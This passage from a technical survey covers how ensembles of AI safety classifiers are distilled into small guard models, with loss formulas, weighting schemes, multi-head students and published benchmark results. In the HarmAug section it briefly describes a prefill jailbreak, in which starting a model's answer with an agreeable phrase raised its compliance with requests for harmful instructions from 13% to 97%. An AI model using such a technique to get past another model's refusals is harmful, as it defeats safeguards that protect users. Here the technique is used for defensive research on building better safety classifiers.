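where v is the logit of the ensemble's score. Without the correction, doubling a high temperature would cut the influence of the soft labels to about a quarter. With it, the slope is about (z − v) / 4 at any high temperature, and the student in effect learns to match the ensemble's logit. Hinton and colleagues derive the general result for any number of classes.

The best temperature depends on the size of the student. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that, in digit experiments, students with at least 300 units per layer did about equally well at every temperature above 8, but a student with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. The paper also reports that human labels help most when they have a considerably lower weight than the soft labels. A small student can't match every soft label exactly, and the human labels push its errors toward the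 correct answer.

With several teachers, the order of softening and averaging affects the target. *Paying more attention to snapshots of Iterative Pruning* (2020), a study of image classifiers, softens each teacher's output first and then averages. At a temperature of 2, this gives targets of 0.55 for A and 0.58 for B, so the two are no longer identical. But an input that all five teachers score at 0.65 also has a target of 0.58, so the target still doesn't show whether the teachers disagreed or agreed on a slightly higher score.

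The same study describes an alternative that compares the student with each teacher separately and averages the divergences. This appears to preserve more information, but at a temperature of 1 it trains the same student:

(1/M) · Σ KL(pₘ ‖ q) = KL(p̄ ‖ q) + I

The last term is the mutual information between the teachers and their verdict, which the previous section used to measure disagreement. It doesn't depend on the student, so training can't reduce it, and it has no effect on what the student learns. For B, the loss never falls below 0.645 bits, and the student reaches this minimum by outputting 0.60.

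Taking soft labels from one randomly chosen teacher for each input gives the same result on average as taking them from the ensemble's mean. *Improving Respiratory Sound Classification with Architecture-Agnostic Knowledge Distillation from Ensembles* (2025) describes both methods. Random selection needs only one teacher run per input but makes the targets noisier.

### Rare harmful examples

Most of a typical transfer set is harmless, so a student can get a low loss by scoring almost everything low. In the corpus of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 67.9% of the prompts were safe, and self-harm, the rarest harm category, had only about 1,300 examples. The researchers gave positive examples of each category extra weight, equal to the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, up to a limit of 12.

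In a test on a student with about 4 million parameters, removing the extra weight reduced the share of harmful prompts the student caught from 48.7% to 26.0%. The other two choices tested, adding training data and correcting the teacher's known mistakes, had effects small enough to be noise. One correction added a missing label to 1,711 prompts containing personal information, which Llama Guard 3 often failed to flag.

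Extra weight on the harmful class also changes the score that the student learns. If the ensemble's score is p and the harmful class has weight w, the loss is lowest when the student answers

q = w · p / (w · p + 1 − p)

With a weight of 3, a target of 0.10 becomes 0.25, and a target of 0.60 becomes 0.82. Developers who want the student's score to match the ensemble's must either correct for this after training or instead include more harmful inputs in the transfer set, which leaves each input's target unchanged.

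### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The KL divergence changes when the two distributions switch places. Forward KL, the version in the loss above, averages over the ensemble's distribution, and reverse KL averages over the student's:

Forward: KL(p̄ ‖ q) = p̄ · ln(p̄ / q) + (1 − p̄) · ln((1 − p̄) / (1 − q))

Reverse: KL(q ‖ p̄) = q · ln(q / p̄) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q) / (1 − p̄))

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses both forward and reverse KL to distil Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter guard model into one with 0.6 billion parameters. The models first output a risk category and can then write an explanation. According to the report, forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, including unlikely text, which can make its output vague. Reverse KL concentrates the student on the teacher's most probable outputs, which reduces variety.

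A student that returns only a probability of harm can in principle match the ensemble's score exactly, which makes forward and reverse KL both 0. The choice between them matters when the student is too small to distinguish inputs that the ensemble scores differently. Suppose a student gives the same score to ten messages, of which the ensemble scores nine at 0.001 and one at 0.9. Forward KL is lowest when the student's score is 0.091, the average of the ensemble's ten scores. Reverse KL is lowest at 0.0025, which barely reflects the harmful message. Forward KL is therefore the safer default for a small safety classifier, because it preserves the average level of risk when the student can't match the individual scores.

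The direction of the divergence also matters if the loss compares the student with each teacher separately. Averaging forward divergences trains the student toward the mean probability, as shown above, while averaging reverse divergences trains it toward the mean logit. For input B, even a student with unlimited capacity would learn 0.60 with forward divergences and 0.68 with reverse divergences.

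The small YuFeng model stays close to its teacher on most tests. The average F1 scores are:

| Type of test | Teacher, 8 billion parameters | Student, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 82.8 | 82.5 |
| General responses | 85.7 | 84.8 |
| Prompts in many languages | 83.9 | 80.8 |
| Responses in many languages | 83.8 | 80.7 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 97.6 | 97.2 |

The student loses about three points on the multilingual tests and less than one on the others. The scores come from one student trained with both divergences, so they don't show how much each contributed.

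### HarmAug and later small guard models

HarmAug, which Lee and colleagues published in 2024, is an early example of distilling a large guard model into one with fewer than a billion parameters. The teacher, Llama Guard 3, had 8 billion parameters, and the student, a text classifier called DeBERTa-v3-large, had 435 million. The existing training dataset, WildGuardMix, contained too few kinds of harmful instructions, so students trained on it generalised poorly to new ones.

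The researchers therefore had a small language model, Gemma 1.1 with 2 billion parameters, write 100,000 more harmful instructions. Because of its safety training, it complied with such requests only 13% of the time, but this rose to 97% when they began its answer with an agreeable phrase. They paired each instruction with a refusal, a harmful response and an empty response, and the teacher labelled all three pairs. They then trained the student on the original and new examples together, weighting the teacher's term and the label's term equally in the loss.

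The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Teacher | Student without the new examples | Student with HarmAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.887 | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.482 | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.813 | 0.834 | 0.827 |

The new examples helped mainly on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, where the classifier sees only a prompt. The student did better than its teacher on average because the teacher did badly on ToxicChat. Over the other three benchmarks, the student averaged 0.863 and the teacher 0.867. The student had also learned from the labels in WildGuardMix, which may explain part of its advantage on that dataset's test. The student's average F1 was 0.736, compared with 0.708 for the teacher and 0.748 for WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters.

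Per token, the student needed 0.6% of the teacher's computation and 25% of its time. Its peak memory use was 3.4 GB, compared with the teacher's 28.8 GB, and processing the WildGuardMix test set cost 2.2 cents instead of 8.3.

Accuracy fell as the DeBERTa students got smaller. With the same method, models with 184, 142 and 71 million parameters averaged 0.809, 0.795 and 0.759, compared with 0.836 for the largest. Size was not the only factor, since a Qwen2 model with 494 million parameters averaged only 0.706. Qwen2 is built to generate text, while DeBERTa reads the whole input in both directions.

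Guo and colleagues at Apple later distilled a 149-million-parameter student that looks up similar labelled examples before it classifies a query. The student kept 98.5% of WildGuard's performance over ten benchmarks, although its teacher had also trained on deliberately misleading examples. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) tested a 300-million-parameter model on the same four benchmarks as HarmAug. On its own, the added training data, which included paraphrases of existing prompts, had little effect on ToxicChat performance. New kinds of harmful instructions may therefore matter more than new wordings of old ones.

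By 2026, small guards were competitive with much larger ones. *GLiGuard*, with 0.3 billion parameters, came within 1.4 F1 points of the best larger model in its comparison. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its guards with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters had average F1 scores of 90.9 and 92.1 on seven prompt benchmarks, the two highest among the open guards it compares. These results suggest that a student of this size is large enough to learn a safety policy well, but none of the comparisons tested whether it can also reproduce the scores of several teachers.

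### Disagreement as a training weight

Some methods use the teachers' disagreement during training without asking the student to predict it. Wu and colleagues give more weight to unlabelled inputs on which the teachers disagree. Where the teachers agree, they argue, the ensemble's answer is no better than a single teacher's, so the student has less to gain from imitating it. The loss for an unlabelled input is

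L = (1 + λ · D) · CE(p̄, q)

D is the average pairwise KL divergence from the previous section, and λ controls how strongly D increases the weight. This λ is separate from the one above, and values of 10 or 15 worked best. For input A, D is 0 and the weight is 1. For input B, D is about 1.43 with natural logarithms, so with λ = 10 the weight is about 15.3. The student's error on B then counts about fifteen times as much as the same error on A.

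The method also adjusts the loss on labelled inputs so that the student relies less on the ensemble if the teachers are often wrong. According to the paper's text, more accurate teachers should have more influence on the ensemble's answer, but the printed formula gives them less, so anyone implementing the method should follow the text.

The tests used five BERT teachers and a student of the same size. The accuracy on three tasks with two classes was:

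| Task | Single model | Plain distillation on unlabelled text | Full method | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 88.8% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 90.6% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 88.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 89.8% |
| Is a film review positive? | 91.6% | 92.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |

The full method kept 81% to 89% of the ensemble's gain over a single model, compared with 43% to 61% for plain distillation. Part of the difference is because the full method used labelled data, while plain distillation used only unlabelled text. But when Wu and colleagues removed the weighting methods one at a time, accuracy fell most without the disagreement weight.

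This weighting changes how much each input affects the student's training, but not the target score. The target for B is still 0.60, the same as for A, and the student has no output for disagreement. If training succeeds, the student matches the ensemble's average more closely on contested inputs, but its output doesn't indicate that they are contested.

For safety classifiers, the benefit of extra weight also depends on why the teachers disagree. If they disagree because of randomness in training, their average is probably better than any single score, and the extra weight is useful. If they follow different policies, the extra weight directs the student's limited capacity toward inputs where the average doesn't represent any policy.

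### Whether soft labels help

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) explain in *Subclass Distillation* why soft labels help less when there are only two classes. The information in a hard label grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, while the information in soft labels about how the teacher generalises grows linearly with the number of classes. They divided ten types of image into two groups and trained a small student to tell the groups apart, which it did with 89.1% accuracy using hard labels and 90.1% using ordinary distillation.

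*Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation* (Loo, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found gains of a similar size on text. In six comparisons on two-class tasks, such as classifying reviews as positive or negative, distillation from one teacher improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points over training on the original labels.

Both studies get more information from the teacher by dividing the two classes into subclasses. Müller and colleagues trained the teacher to split each group of images into five subclasses of its own, and a student that learned to predict them reached 91.4%, about the same as the 91.3% for a student trained on the ten true types. Safety classifiers often already have subclasses in their categories of harm. If the teachers use the same categories, a student trained on their category scores may learn more than one trained on a single score,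 even if the operator needs only a yes-or-no decision.

Soft labels have shown little or no benefit in tests on guard models. For HarmAug, Lee and colleagues trained students on the teacher's soft labels at several temperatures and on its hard labels. Hard labels gave the best results, so they used them in all their main experiments, which meant the student learned the teacher's verdicts but not its confidence in them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, soft labels from a larger classifier and hard labels from the process that generated the training data worked about equally well for Anthropic's probes, which are small classifiers that read a chatbot's internal activations. On medical tables, *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* found that hard labels were better for one type of student, by 0.034 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

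Hard labels can also be enough to train a strong guard without teacher scores. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a classifier with 395 million parameters on the verdicts in a public dataset of 127,465 conversations. Its average F1 score was 82.9, compared with 82.1 for a guard with about 1 billion parameters and 82.5 for one with about 3 billion, both of which write out their reasoning first. The classifier also remained accurate when Na deliberately corrupted some of the training labels, where soft labels might otherwise have had an advantage.

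Many guard models give scores near 0 or 1, so their soft labels are almost the same as their hard labels. Na found that a guard's confidence moves toward 0 or 1 when it reasons before answering, so distilling that guard's scores would likely add little to distilling its verdicts.

An ensemble changes this, because its average score can be moderate even when every teacher's score is extreme, if the teachers disagree. A majority vote hides that disagreement. The tests on guard models used a single teacher or a single source of labels, so they don't show that a majority vote is as good a target as an average. They also measured how well the students separate harmful from harmless inputs, and a student can do this well even if its scores are far from the ensemble's. An operator who wants to keep the ensemble's thresholds, or to send borderline inputs for review, has reason to prefer soft labels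 even if they don't improve accuracy.

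## Students with a separate output for each teacher

A student can keep its teachers' disagreement if it returns one score per teacher instead of a combined score. In the usual design, a shared network processes the input once, and several small output layers, called heads, each imitate one teacher. The average of the heads' scores replaces the ensemble's combined score, and their spread replaces the teachers' disagreement. Most experiments with this design use images, and in several of them the heads became much more alike than the teachers.

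### One divergence per teacher

The best-known multi-head student is Hydra, from Tran and colleagues. The standard loss for a student with one output compares its score q with the teachers' average p̄:

L = KL(p̄ ‖ q)

Hydra's loss compares each head's score qₘ with the score pₘ of its own teacher, then averages the results:

L = (1/M) · Σ KL(pₘ ‖ qₘ), summed over the teachers m = 1 to M

This loss computes a divergence for each teacher and then averages them. With a single output, this wouldn't change what the student learns, as the previous section showed, so the benefit comes from the separate heads. For input B, which three teachers score at 0.95 and two at 0.075, a student with one output can't get the loss below 0.645 bits. A student with five heads can match each teacher's score exactly and reduce the loss to 0. The average of its heads is still 0.60, and their mutual information is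 0.645 bits, the same as the teachers'.

### Hydra's training and results

Training has two phases. In the first, the student has one head and learns the ensemble's average until training converges. The researchers then copy that head once for each remaining teacher, and in the second phase each head learns to match its own teacher. With other starting points for the heads, training sometimes failed to converge, and when it did converge, it usually took longer.

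Tran and colleagues distilled 50 teachers on each of two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). For CIFAR-10, the body used the teachers' architecture without its last block of layers, and each head had its own version of that block. The researchers compared Hydra with a Dirichlet student, which predicts a distribution over the teachers' outputs and is covered in the next section. The table shows the average gap between each student's mutual information and the ensemble's, so lower is better.

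| Test images | Hydra | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotated | 0.053 | 0.294 |
| MNIST, shifted sideways | 0.155 | 0.194 |
| Clothing, for students trained on MNIST | 0.272 | 0.164 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.098 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 0.094 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR-10, translated | 0.165 | 0.133 |
| House numbers, for students trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.361 | 0.392 |

Hydra was far closer to the ensemble on rotated digits, but slightly worse on all three versions of CIFAR-10. On the plain and skewed versions, results varied much more between training runs than between methods. The table leaves out unaltered MNIST digits because the paper's figures for the Dirichlet student on them contradict each other.

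The gap of 0.098 on CIFAR-10 is nearly as large as the ensemble's average mutual information, which was 0.106. Hydra's average was 0.007, so its heads kept only about 7% of the disagreement. Hydra's accuracy was 89.9%, slightly above the 89.3% of a student with one output but below the ensemble's 92.3%.

### Why heads become alike

Teachers hardly disagree on data they have memorised, as the previous section noted. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) measured the average pairwise KL divergence among four CIFAR-10 networks as 0.022 on the training images and 0.225 on the test images. *Functional Ensemble Distillation* (Penso, Achituve and Fetaya, 2022) found the same pattern in 120 networks trained on CIFAR-100. Two of these networks chose the same class for 97.5% of training images, but for only 72.0% of test images. A student distilled on the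 training images therefore gets little disagreement to learn from, and if its heads start as identical copies, little in the training signal makes them differ.

Operators can avoid part of this problem by distilling on fresh traffic, but most traffic is harmless, and the teachers agree on most of it. Suppose one input in a hundred resembles B and the teachers are unanimous about the rest. If all five heads output 0.60 on the inputs like B, the average loss would rise by only 0.006 bits, so training the heads to differ would reduce the loss very little. Adding more disputed inputs to the transfer set, or weighting them more heavily, would make that reduction larger.

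Heads can also be trained directly to differ from one another. Ferianc and Rodrigues (2022), in *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation*, trained all the heads in one phase and found that Hydra's loss alone produced no diversity. They penalised similarity between each head's weights and the average weights across heads. With 20 teachers on CIFAR-10, this reduced calibration error from 4.8% to 3.7% and left accuracy almost unchanged. However, the penalty doesn't depend on the teachers' scores, so it could also make heads disagree on inputs where the teachers agree.

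Ferianc and Rodrigues also report that with about five teachers, the students captured almost none of the ensemble's uncertainty, whatever the settings. The ensembles of guard models described earlier had only three or four members. Guards trained on different data probably disagree more than networks that differ only in their random seed, which would make the disagreement easier for the heads to learn, but nobody appears to have tested this.

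### Perturbing inputs to expose disagreement

Nam and colleagues changed the training images instead of the loss. At each step, their method picks one teacher T at random, draws a random weight for each class, and finds the small change to the image that most increases the weighted sum of that teacher's outputs:

x′ = x + η · ∇ₓ(w · T(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(w · T(x))‖

Here x is the image, w holds the random weights, and η is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓ measures how the weighted sum changes with each pixel. All the teachers then score the altered image x′, and each part of the student learns to match its teacher's score. The method assumes that a change computed for one teacher also affects the others, but in different directions.

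The altered images raised the teachers' average divergence on the training set from 0.022 to 0.476, while random noise raised it only to 0.025. The students were BatchEnsembles, in which several subnetworks share most of their weights, with slight adjustments for each subnetwork. Unlike heads on a shared body, each subnetwork must process the input from the beginning.

On test images, the method tripled the student's disagreement, raising its subnetworks' divergence from 0.008 to 0.024, but this was still only about a tenth of the teachers' 0.225. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 80.5% to 81.9%, close to the ensemble's 82.5%. Much smaller students, with about 1% of the ensemble's parameters, improved only from 75.2% to 76.0%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed.

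In a follow-up, *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for images on which the teachers disagree but the student's subnetworks still agree. With four teachers on CIFAR-100, this raised a BatchEnsemble student's accuracy from 78.7% with the earlier perturbation to 79.6%, and cut its calibration error from 0.123 to 0.066. They also averaged the subnetworks into one network after training. This network was slightly more accurate, at 80.0%, and took no more compute to run than a single model, but it has only one output and so provides no disagreement signal.

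Neither perturbation can be applied directly to text, because a word can't change by a small amount as a pixel can. A developer could alter the vectors that represent words, but guards built on different base models use different vectors, so they couldn't share the altered input. The random weights also matter less with two classes, because they only determine whether the change raises or lowers the chosen teacher's score.

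The idea behind the follow-up is easier to apply. During training, a developer can search the transfer set for texts where the stored teacher scores differ but the student's heads agree, and train on those texts more often.

### Multi-head students on text

*Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Hydra on three binary text classification tasks. The teachers were four versions of the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned with LoRA from different random starts, and the students used a smaller model, DistilRoBERTa. The paper compared Hydra with four separate small students, one per teacher, and with its own method, Gaussian distillation. Gaussian distillation also uses a shared body, but it treats the head weights as random draws from a normal distribution instead of learning a fixed set for each teacher. Each cell gives the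 accuracy, followed by the calibration error.

| Task | Teachers | Separate students | Hydra | Gaussian distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? | 75.1%, 0.177 | 67.2%, 0.131 | 62.8%, 0.233 | 67.1%, 0.097 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 87.3%, 0.048 | 83.1%, 0.098 | 82.2%, 0.118 | 83.1%, 0.107 |
| Does a word have the same sense twice? | 68.0%, 0.091 | 65.0%, 0.167 | 65.1%, 0.263 | 66.2%, 0.160 |

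Hydra had the worst calibration of the three kinds of student on every task, and it was clearly less accurate on the first. Sharing a body therefore seems to hurt performance on text, at least for a student this small. The researchers measured only accuracy, likelihood and calibration, so we can't tell how much disagreement each student kept.

### A random input in place of heads

Functional ensemble distillation, by Penso and colleagues, gives the student random noise along with the input, instead of a separate head for each teacher. Each noise sample makes the student behave like one plausible teacher, so running it several times with different noise gives a spread of predictions.

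During training, the researchers join each teacher's predictions on a batch of inputs into one long list, and do the same for each draw of noise. The loss, called the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two sets of lists:

MMD² = average of k(p, p′) + average of k(q, q′) − 2 · average of k(p, q)

Here p and p′ are teachers' lists, q and q′ are the student's, and k measures the similarity of two lists. The loss is low when the student's lists resemble the teachers' lists and vary about as much. Each list covers a whole batch, so the student also learns how predictions for different messages are related. For example, a teacher that is strict about one drug-related message may also be strict about another. A distribution predicted separately for each message can't represent this connection.

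The researchers trained the student on blends of two training images, called mixup, to expose more disagreement. The 120 CIFAR-100 teachers agreed on 88.6% of the blends, compared with 97.5% of the original images. Agreement in the table is the chance that two teachers, two heads or two draws of noise choose the same class for a test image.

| Model on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
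| 120 teachers | 77.8% | 72.0% |
| Functional distillation, original images | 68.3% | 97.6% |
| Functional distillation, blended images | 74.6% | 88.2% |
| Hydra | 69.6% | 93.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the blended images. Penso and colleagues report no test of Hydra with blended images, so the table doesn't show that random noise works better than separate heads. Even the best student's outputs disagreed with one another much less than the teachers' outputs did.

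The student needs about as much memory as one teacher, however many teachers there are, but it must run again for each draw of noise. It also needs enough noise during training, or it gives nearly the same answer for every draw. No draw corresponds to a particular teacher, so the operator of a safety classifier can't tell which policy produced a high score.

### Several small models instead of one

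If a shared body makes heads too similar, a developer can train several small models with nothing in common. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, did this with draft models, small language models that propose text for a larger one to check. They estimate the large model's knowledge uncertainty from the drafts' predictions:

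(1/K) · Σ KL(qₖ ‖ p) = (1/K) · Σ KL(qₖ ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

K is the number of drafts, qₖ is the prediction of draft k, q̄ is the drafts' average prediction, and p is the large model's average prediction, which another distilled model approximates. The first term on the right is the drafts' mutual information, which measures how much they disagree. The second is the distance between q̄ and p, which adds uncertainty when the drafts agree with one another but not with the large model.

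The researchers tested this on school mathematics problems. They made several versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by adding random noise to its weights, and treated the disagreement among them as the true uncertainty. The draft models had 3 billion parameters each, and the main method trained six of them on separate parts of the data.

| Drafts | Error of the estimate | Rank correlation with the true uncertainty |
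|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.327 | 0.878 |
| Same data, different starting noise | 0.317 | 0.916 |
| Separate data, different starting noise | 0.314 | 0.918 |
| Separate data only | 0.204 | 0.917 |

Training the drafts on separate data made the size of their uncertainty estimates more accurate but hardly changed how the estimates ranked the inputs. The gain disappeared when the drafts started from different noise, so separate data alone doesn't explain it. In a test of whether the uncertainty could identify wrong answers, drafts with and without this distillation did almost equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.784 and 0.785 respectively, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drafts were already working language models before distillation.

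An operator who only wants to send the most uncertain inputs for review may gain little from this kind of distillation, because that only requires ranking inputs well by uncertainty. Setting a fixed threshold on disagreement also requires an accurate estimate of the amount of disagreement. Applying the approach to safety classifiers would mean running several small guards on every message. Six guards with 0.3 billion parameters each would have 1.8 billion in total, fewer than many single guards but six times as many as one small student.

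### What heads add to a guard model

Heads can be much cheaper than separate models. Suppose a guard's body summarises each message as 4,096 numbers, and each head is linear, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of those numbers, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. Five heads then need

5 × (4,096 + 1) = 20,485 weights

Five heads that each produce one score add about 0.0003% to the size of a model with 8 billion parameters. If each head instead scored thirteen categories of harm, the five would have about 266,000 weights in total, which is still negligible.

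Larger heads add many more weights. A full transformer layer of this width has about 200 million, so giving each of five heads its own layer would add about a billion. In Hydra's CIFAR-10 experiment, each of the 50 heads contained a block of layers, and the student had 14 times as many parameters as a single network and needed almost 7 times as much computation.

Linear heads add little computation, but they only take weighted sums of the body's features, so the body must compute nearly everything the teachers' scores depend on. Even if only two of five teachers recognise a coded term for a drug, the body must learn to detect it for any head to reproduce those two teachers' scores. Developers can start with linear heads, check on held-out text whether each one matches its teacher, and enlarge only those that don't.

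### Teachers with different policies

Each head corresponds to a known teacher, so an operator can set a separate threshold for each head and change which heads count without retraining the student. For example, if only some of the teachers' policies prohibit requests for pirated films, a service that allows such requests can ignore those teachers' heads, while another service that uses the same student can rely on them.

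Named heads also help to separate disagreement about policy from disagreement within a policy. If the teachers fall into groups that each follow one policy, the mutual information splits into two parts:

I = [H(p̄) − Σ s_g · H(p̄_g)] + [Σ s_g · H(p̄_g) − (1/M) · Σ H(pₘ)]

Here s_g is the share of teachers in group g, and p̄_g is that group's average score. The first bracket measures disagreement between the groups, and the second measures disagreement within them. Suppose three teachers follow policy X and two follow policy Y. The scores for input B can then have very different meanings:

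| Scores under policy X | Scores under policy Y | Between policies | Within policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.075, 0.075 | 0.645 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.075 | 0.95, 0.075 | 0.015 bits | 0.630 bits |

The first case calls for a choice between the policies, while the second suggests a gap in the teachers' knowledge or an ambiguous text. The calculation needs at least one policy with two or more teachers, since disagreement within a group can't be measured from a single teacher. The heads must also stay distinct, because heads that have become alike can hide both kinds of disagreement.

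### Replacing a teacher

When a developer replaces one teacher, only the new one has to score the transfer set. The developer can then freeze the body and train only a new head. This is quick for a linear head, because the body's output for each text can be stored and reused. The remaining heads give the same scores as before, so their thresholds stay valid, but any threshold on the average or the disagreement needs checking. Removing a teacher only requires deleting its head. A student trained by functional distillation has no part specific to one teacher, so it would need retraining after either change.

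Some evidence suggests that a distilled body can support new heads. Park and colleagues froze bodies trained on CIFAR-10, swapped the labels of the classes, and trained new heads on the changed labels. The body from Gaussian distillation worked better than those from Hydra and ordinary training, even with plenty of new data. But the images were of the same kinds as before, so the body already had the features it needed.

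A new guard may cover a kind of harm that none of the earlier teachers did, and a frozen body may not detect it. The new head would then match its teacher poorly on held-out text, and the developer would have to retrain the body and all the heads together, using the stored scores of the remaining teachers, and then recalibrate every threshold.

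## Students that predict the spread of the teachers' scores

A student can predict the teachers' combined score and how far apart their individual scores are. This takes only two outputs, however many teachers there are, but it doesn't show which teachers gave scores that differed from the rest, or whether those teachers follow different policies.

The simplest design adds an output head that predicts the teachers' variance or mutual information. Ensemble distribution distillation instead trains the student to predict a whole distribution over the teachers' scores, from which both the verdict and the disagreement can be computed. Researchers have tested both designs on text, but not on safety classifiers. Some common ways of parameterizing the distribution cannot represent strong disagreement.

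### A second head for the variance

The usual distillation loss needs only one more term, called an auxiliary loss:

L = KL(p̄ ‖ q) + λ · (v − v̂)²

The first term compares the student's score q with the teachers' average p̄. In the second term, v is the variance of the teachers' scores, v̂ is the output of the second head, and λ is the weight of the auxiliary loss. Developers can calculate v from the stored scores, so they don't need to run the teachers again. They can replace the variance with mutual information.

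The weight λ on the variance term matters when the student is too small to match both the average and the variance of the teachers' scores. For input B, which three teachers score at 0.95 and two at 0.075, the average is 0.60 and the variance is 0.184. With λ = 1, predicting a variance of 0 adds 0.034 to the loss. Predicting a score of 0.47 instead of 0.60 adds the same amount, and would let the message through at a threshold of 0.5. With λ = 10, predicting a variance of 0 adds as much to the loss as predicting a score of 0.22. If the weight is too large, training therefore improves the student's prediction of disagreement even when this causes serious errors in its verdicts.

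The right weight also depends on the measure, because for B the square of the mutual information (0.645 bits) is about twelve times the square of the variance.

No published study appears to have measured how verdicts worsen as the weight grows. A developer can choose a weight by training students with several values, including 0, and comparing their misses and false positives on held-out labelled text. The largest weight that keeps both close to their levels at 0 is a reasonable choice.

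Another option is to train the student on the verdict first, then freeze its body and train only the second head. Training the second head then can't change the verdicts, so the weight no longer matters. But the body was trained only to predict the verdict, so it may have discarded details that predict disagreement.

The two outputs can also contradict each other. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of q have a variance of at most q · (1 − q), which is 0.24 for an average of 0.60. To respect this limit, the second head can predict a fraction r between 0 and 1:

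v̂ = r · q · (1 − q)

The correct fraction is 0 for input A, which all five teachers score at 0.60, and about 0.77 for B.

### Tests of spread heads

The closest test on text comes from machine translation. In *Who Needs Decoders?*, Fathullah, Radmard and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three copies of the T5 language model to translate English into German and calculated their mutual information on each sentence. They then froze a T5 encoder and trained a small network on top of it to predict that mutual information.

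Their loss rewards the correct order of the sentences instead of the correct values. For a batch of n sentences, it is the negative of Spearman's rank correlation:

L = −[1 − 6 · Σ (rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)² / (n · (n² − 1))]

Here rᵢ is the rank of sentence i by the teachers' mutual information, and r̂ᵢ is its rank by the student's prediction. Ranks change in jumps, so the researchers used a smooth approximation that works with gradient-based training.

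On talks like those in the training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.54 to 0.56 with the teachers' mutual information, depending on the student's size. Students trained by distribution distillation, a more complicated method, reached 0.44 to 0.55, and the gap was largest for the smallest student. The head therefore recovered only part of the ordering, but it did at least as well as distribution distillation.

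The head was also better than the ensemble at detecting text from other sources, such as news and medical writing. Fathullah and colleagues suggest this is because they calculated the training targets on reference translations, while the ensemble had to use its own imperfect translations. The head was 46 times faster than a single large translation model because it didn't have to write a translation. A safety classifier that returns only a score writes no text, so neither advantage would apply to it.

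A ranking loss also works poorly when teachers mostly agree. In a related speech recognition experiment, the teacher transcribed many recordings perfectly, so many targets were equal. The researchers switched to Pearson correlation, which uses the targets' values rather than their order. Moderation traffic would cause the same problem, because teachers would barely disagree on thousands of harmless messages, and the order of those messages would be mostly noise.

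Other tests used setups less like an ensemble of classifiers. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) distilled the variety in one language model's sampled answers into a small student that receives only the question. On two question-answering benchmarks, the student predicted false answers about as well as repeated sampling. Fathullah and colleagues cite DUDES, an image model that labels each region of a picture and has a second head for knowledge uncertainty.

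Most studies of losses that match variance directly are about predicting quantities. Ferianc and Rodrigues add the variance between teachers to the average noise that each teacher predicts, and train the student to match the sum. The sum alone doesn't show how much of it comes from disagreement, so a loss for safety classifiers should keep the variance between teachers as a separate target.

### Ensemble distribution distillation

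Instead of choosing one measure of spread, a student can predict a curve that describes where the teachers' scores lie. Malinin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 with the Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible set of class probabilities. With two classes, harmful and harmless, it becomes the Beta distribution:

f(p) = p^(α − 1) · (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

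The variable p is a possible score, and B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total area under the curve 1. Raising α relative to β moves the curve toward 1. If both parameters are large, the curve has a narrow peak, which means the teachers agree. If both are 1, the curve is flat, and if both are below 1, it is U-shaped, with most scores near 0 or 1.

The student has two raw outputs, z₁ and z₂, and exponentials turn them into positive parameters, α = exp(z₁) and β = exp(z₂). Training maximises the likelihood of every teacher's score, so the loss for one input is

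L = ln B(α, β) − (1/M) · Σ [(α − 1) · ln pₘ + (β − 1) · ln(1 − pₘ)]

The sum runs over the M teachers. The loss uses no human labels, and developers don't have to choose a weight between verdict and disagreement. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* describes the lack of a weight as a limitation because developers can't prioritize the verdict.

After training, one run of the student gives all the quantities an operator needs:

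- Verdict: q = α / (α + β)
- Variance: q · (1 − q) / (α + β + 1)
- Data uncertainty in bits: D = [ψ(α + β + 1) − q · ψ(α + 1) − (1 − q) · ψ(β + 1)] / ln 2
- Mutual information: I = H(q) − D

The digamma function ψ is the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function and is available in standard software. Adding the same positive number to both raw outputs leaves the verdict unchanged but increases α + β, which reduces the predicted disagreement.

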